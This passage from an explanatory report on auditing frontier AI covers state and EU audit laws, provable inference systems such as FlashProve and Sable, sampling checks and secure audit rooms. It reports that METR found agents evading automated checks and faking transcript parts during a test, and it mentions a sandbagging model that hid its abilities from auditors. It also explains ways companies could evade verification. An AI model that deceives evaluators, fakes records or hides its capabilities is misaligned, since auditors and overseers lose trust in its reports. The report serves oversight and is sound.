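Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so they may see less than the auditor they rely on. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

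Only the attorney general can sue for violations such as failing to conduct an audit. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far below the EU's maximum for a large company.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. SB 53 does not require an audit.

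Goyal and colleagues write that the July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the law defines these incidents narrowly. Illinois copied the definition closely, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. It covers four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
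2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack is not known to have hurt anyone, which excludes the first and third kinds, or to have caused damage near $1 billion. The fourth kind does not require injury and is the closest fit, since METR found agents that tried to evade automated checks and some that faked parts of their transcripts. But the agents were taking a test, and the law exempts behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

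That test measured hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the exception does not apply. The regulator would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI had the transcripts and made the first judgement on both points. Illinois's shorter deadline would not have helped, because it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

### Bills and a voluntary pledge

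Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Neither bill had made audits compulsory by July 2026, when Levi and colleagues described Illinois as the only state that required them.

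The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the US House of Representatives and gives auditors no rights unless it becomes law. Goyal and colleagues noted in November 2026 that federal proposals included audits of frontier AI companies. A federal law could replace much of the Illinois regime, because Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead if those rules include audits and incident reports at least equivalent to its own.

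For now, the main federal measure is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary and doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only a legal mandate would change this.

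### When an auditor asks for the training data

Suppose a developer announces that it removed instructions for making pathogens from its pretraining text, and that its model is therefore safe to release. An auditor wants to search the text to check whether the instructions were removed.

In the EU, the Commission could use Article 91 to ask how the filter worked. It could also ask for the training text if it can show that it needs it to assess compliance. The Commission is less certain to get the text under Article 92, which gives access to the "model", because the provider could argue that the training text is not part of the model. The Commission could reply that the regulation allows access like an employee's, and that some employees can search the text.

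The provider's side of this argument is stronger because lawmakers named training data in the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not in Article 92. Before the amendments of July 2026, Article 74 of the AI Act gave national authorities "full access" to the training data of these high-risk systems.

In Illinois, the auditor could argue that she needs the text because the Act forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and the developer has made a statement about that risk. The developer could let her search the text on site and take away only the number of matches. If it refused, she could report the refusal as a violation, because the section of the Act she is auditing against also gives her the right of access. The developer would struggle to justify redacting that finding as a trade secret.

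| Law or pledge | What the auditor can get | How it protects trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A description of the data, and possibly the data, but only for the Commission and its experts | The Commission and its experts must keep secrets, but the company may have to justify each claim of secrecy |
| EU Code of Practice | Whatever information the signatory considers appropriate | Evaluators follow security and confidentiality rules |
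| Illinois SB 315 | The data, if reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer can require on-site review, forbid copying and redact the report |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | The developer can redact what it publishes |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company agrees to | The company negotiates its own terms |

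## Provable inference and secure rooms: checking a model without handing it over

Legal access to a model doesn't let an auditor confirm that customers are getting the model she tested. The company may have changed it since, stored its weights at lower precision or passed some requests to a cheaper model. *NanoZK* (2026) calls this model substitution and notes that only contracts currently deter it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of an expert workshop, says that proving which version is running is feasible with current methods and can show whether an evaluator's results still apply.

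### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The company first has to commit to one model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, much like the hash that could fix the text of METR's full report. The company cannot later find different weights with the same fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from a well-designed fingerprint.

The company must then show that the committed weights produced a particular answer. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which the customer can check without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. Few customers have the computers to repeat it, and handing over the weights would expose the company's secret. The check always accepts a correctly made proof of a true claim, almost never accepts a false claim, and reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

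Checking can take far less work than running the model. A model computes its answer through billions of multiplications, additions and table lookups. The prover records the intermediate results and treats them as values of a polynomial, a formula such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1 but with far more terms. If the prover changes even one result, it gets a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The checker can therefore compare values at a few random points instead of checking every recorded result.

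Suppose the polynomial has degree one billion and there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ points to choose from. A false polynomial then passes at one random point with probability at most 10⁹ ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁹), or about 6 in 100 billion. A real system must also show that the recorded results follow the model's arithmetic and that the prover fixed them before it knew the points. To keep the weights secret, the prover mixes random numbers into the values it reveals.

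### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype of such a system, on 2 November 2026. It developed the software with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic tested it on one model, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only part of its network for each token, about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters.

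1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that rounding can't change the result from one run to the next.
2. It commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat it. Customers download a fingerprint of 6.5 megabytes.
3. It answers requests and generates a proof for each one. On one H100 chip, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.
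4. The customer checks the proof, which is about 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens. This takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The proof for a request of that length takes 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 9.3 seconds of chip time, which costs about half a cent at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip. A service with a million such requests a day would need about 108 chips for proofs alone. The proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as vLLM needs to process the same text as a prompt. Generating a reply takes more time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that mostly generates replies.

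This is still a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Anthropic proved the security of the protocol in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. It wrote two programs to check proofs, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but the fast one has no formal guarantee. Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system.

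FlashProve is also far from what a commercial service needs. According to Infobae, it handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and someone who measures how long the proofs take might learn something about the weights. It also assumes that the model always picks its most probable next token, whereas most services add some randomness to the choice.

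Converting the model to whole numbers also changes its output. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the converted model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the lower rate applied independently to every token of a reply, only 0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09% of 100-token replies would match throughout. Models' own replies are probably more predictable than the test texts, but in Anthropic's trial, none of 192 stored replies from the ordinary model matched the converted model at every position (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). An honest company that served the ordinary model would therefore fail the strict check. It would have to serve the converted model to everyone or accept a check that tolerates some differences.

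*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to remove this obstacle by proving answers from ordinary production software, including the random choice of tokens. Nobody else seems to have confirmed this. The largest complete example in the summary is a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds of chip time. Part of the argument that the proof reveals no secret information is unfinished.

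### What a valid proof leaves open

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a given stretch of text. A customer who wants assurance about a whole reply has to ask for every token to be checked, which Anthropic found did not measurably slow the prover. Even then, if someone cuts off the end of a reply, such as a warning about a drug's side effects, the rest passes as a shorter reply.

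The customer also needs the right fingerprint. A dishonest company could commit to the cheap model, call it the expensive one and supply valid proofs for every answer. An auditor can prevent this by demanding proofs during her own tests and publishing the fingerprint with her report. Customers can then compare it with the one their provider uses.

A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the software around them. If Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, they would have the same fingerprint, and a customer could not tell from a proof whether the safety filters were on. A secret system prompt also makes checking difficult, because the checker needs the full text the model received.

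A proof can also be valid when the model it identifies is dangerous. In the sandbagging game, the only model the auditors thought fit to deploy was hiding its abilities. If a company had served that model with FlashProve, every customer could have confirmed that it was the model the auditors had approved, but the approval would still have been wrong. The same would be true if the auditors had tested for the wrong abilities.

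### Spot checks by recomputation

An auditor who can use the weights has a much cheaper method. She picks some answers at random, runs the same requests through the approved model and compares the results. If the company substitutes another model for a fraction *f* of its answers, and she checks *k* of them, her chance of finding at least one substitution is

chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the company substitutes 1% of answers and 300 are checked, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. If the company gave a million answers, recomputing 300 adds only 0.03% to its computing. If it replaces only one answer in a thousand, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. A company that cheated a single small customer would probably not be caught.

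The formula assumes that the company can't predict or influence her choice. The company should publish a hash of each day's log before she picks, so that it can't replace suspicious entries afterwards. It could still leave answers out of the log, but customers could catch this by looking for their own answers.

It also assumes that recomputation always detects a substitute model and never flags an honest answer. Rounding makes exact matches unreliable, so a practical check has to tolerate small differences. Solberg describes one such check, TOPLOC, which compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest company would have about three flagged answers in 300, the same number a perfect check would flag for a company that used a substitute for 1% of its answers. The auditor therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate first.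 If she loosens the check to reduce that rate, she may miss a close substitute, such as the same model at lower precision.

For a closed model, an auditor must recompute the sampled answers on the developer's machines, where the developer could load the wrong weights for this check too. The auditor could instead ask for cryptographic proofs of only the sampled answers. With FlashProve, 300 proofs would take about 47 minutes to generate on one chip and 85 minutes to check. The developer would still have to serve every user the version of the model converted for proofs, because it could not later prove an answer that came from the ordinary version.

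Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including where it stops and any random sampling of tokens, and has handled texts of up to 16,384 tokens. A proof for 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters costs 6.4 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so at present it suits open-weight models.

| Method | What the checker needs | Extra computing | Main weakness |
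|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a sample | The weights, or supervised use of them | One run per sampled answer | Misses rare substitutions; rounding can cause false alarms |
| FlashProve | Fingerprint, request, reply and proof | 70 to 95 times that of processing the text as a prompt | Short texts and a converted model only |
| Sable | The same | 41 to 50 times that of running the converted model | Gradually reveals the weights |
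| Trusted hardware | A signed report from the chip | Usually little | Whoever owns the server may tamper with it |

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) offers a compromise between methods that need little computation and more rigorous ones. One of its two protocols ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a model with 7 billion parameters, but it gives weaker guarantees.

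### Proofs about training

None of these methods shows how a company made the weights. Suppose a developer says it removed instructions for making pathogens from its training text, and an auditor searches that text and finds none. She still doesn't know whether the developer trained the model only on that text.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer keep a record of the training data, the code, the random seed and a series of checkpoints, and commit to it. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed next and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Fixing the seed in advance prevents the developer from trying many random orders of the data and keeping a convenient one.

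Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so she can retrain only a few segments. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer tampered with one, retraining 30 gives her a 3% chance of including the altered one. For a run the size of Grok 4's, estimated earlier at $700 million, retraining 30 segments would cost about $21 million.

Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computation. Models temporarily memorize text they have just trained on, so a checkpoint should predict the most recent training text unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed text it never used. The test can help an auditor check whether a developer included its safety examples. It is less useful for detecting secret additions, because the auditor can't test for a document she doesn't have. For example, a few pages about a toxin added to one segment could go undetected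 by both tests.

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would exclude such additions and keep the data private, but it would be very expensive because training covers trillions of tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining V3-Base, or about $5.3 million at $2 an hour, slightly more than the earlier estimate from the formula. At 72 times the cost of the run, one of FlashProve's measured ratios, the proof would cost about $380 million. At the same ratio, a proof for Grok 4 would cost about $50 billion.

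Existing results are for much smaller models. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that their system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a proof of training for language models. Even if such proofs became practical, the auditor would still have to judge whether the committed text is harmless, and a search for known phrases can miss a paraphrase.

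### Secure rooms, hosted tools and trusted hardware

An auditor who has to read the training text or examine the model's internal activity needs supervised access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the risks. The report draws on three workshops that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held in late 2025 with AI companies, evaluators and security experts. It covers closed models and private evaluators, but not regulators. Google supported the project.

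Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and plan as if someone will break in. They group protective measures as technical, procedural or contractual, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. This matters because even an honest evaluator can have secrets stolen if its security is poor.

Developers can supervise access in several ways. In a secure room, the auditor works on the developer's computer, without an internet connection or her own devices. With developer-hosted tools, she works from elsewhere and sends requests, such as "train the model on these examples" or "return the activity of this layer", while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Trusted hardware encrypts data while a chip processes it, and produces a signed report of the software loaded on it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via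 Trusted Virtual Machines* describes such a system for protecting both model weights and users' data.

The table lists the seven risks that Hurel and colleagues identify, with rough judgements of how well each arrangement protects against them.

| Risk | Secure room | Developer-hosted tools | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Good, if nobody can carry files out | Good, if the tools never return weights | Good against hackers, weaker against someone with the server in hand |
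| Rebuilding its abilities, for example from its answers | Good for answers, poor for methods the auditor remembers | Poor without limits on queries | Poor |
| Tampering with the model | Good with read-only access | Good if training changes only a separate copy | Fair, since the signed report can expose altered software |
| Jailbreaks | Poor, because a short prompt is easy to remember | Poor | Poor |
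| Accidental exposure | Good for files, poor for conversations | Fair | Fair |
| Stolen passwords | Good, if they work only in the room | Poor without further checks | Fair, since a thief could use the model but not read its weights |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Good | Fair, if accounts expire automatically | Poor without an expiry date |

Trusted hardware can also let an auditor test a model without showing the developer her questions. She sends encrypted questions to a sealed server, the developer sends encrypted weights, and only the scores come out. Both sides must first inspect the program that computes the scores, since a badly written one could leak the questions or weights.

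They also have to trust the hardware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, notes that the signed reports of Nvidia's H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail, on current Intel and AMD servers. They extracted secret keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness if the company being audited owns the servers and can open them whenever it likes.

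Lawyers in copyright lawsuits have already used secure rooms. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data at its San Francisco office. They were to work on a computer without an internet connection and could take notes but not copy the data. In a separate case, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines it provided. They told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased a week of their search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not use it to show where the newspapers' articles appeared in the training data. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the lawyers had requested.

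An auditor who works on a developer's machine runs the same risk. The agreement should let her keep her search terms, her results and a hash of each day's work outside the developer's control. She can do this without taking any of the training text.
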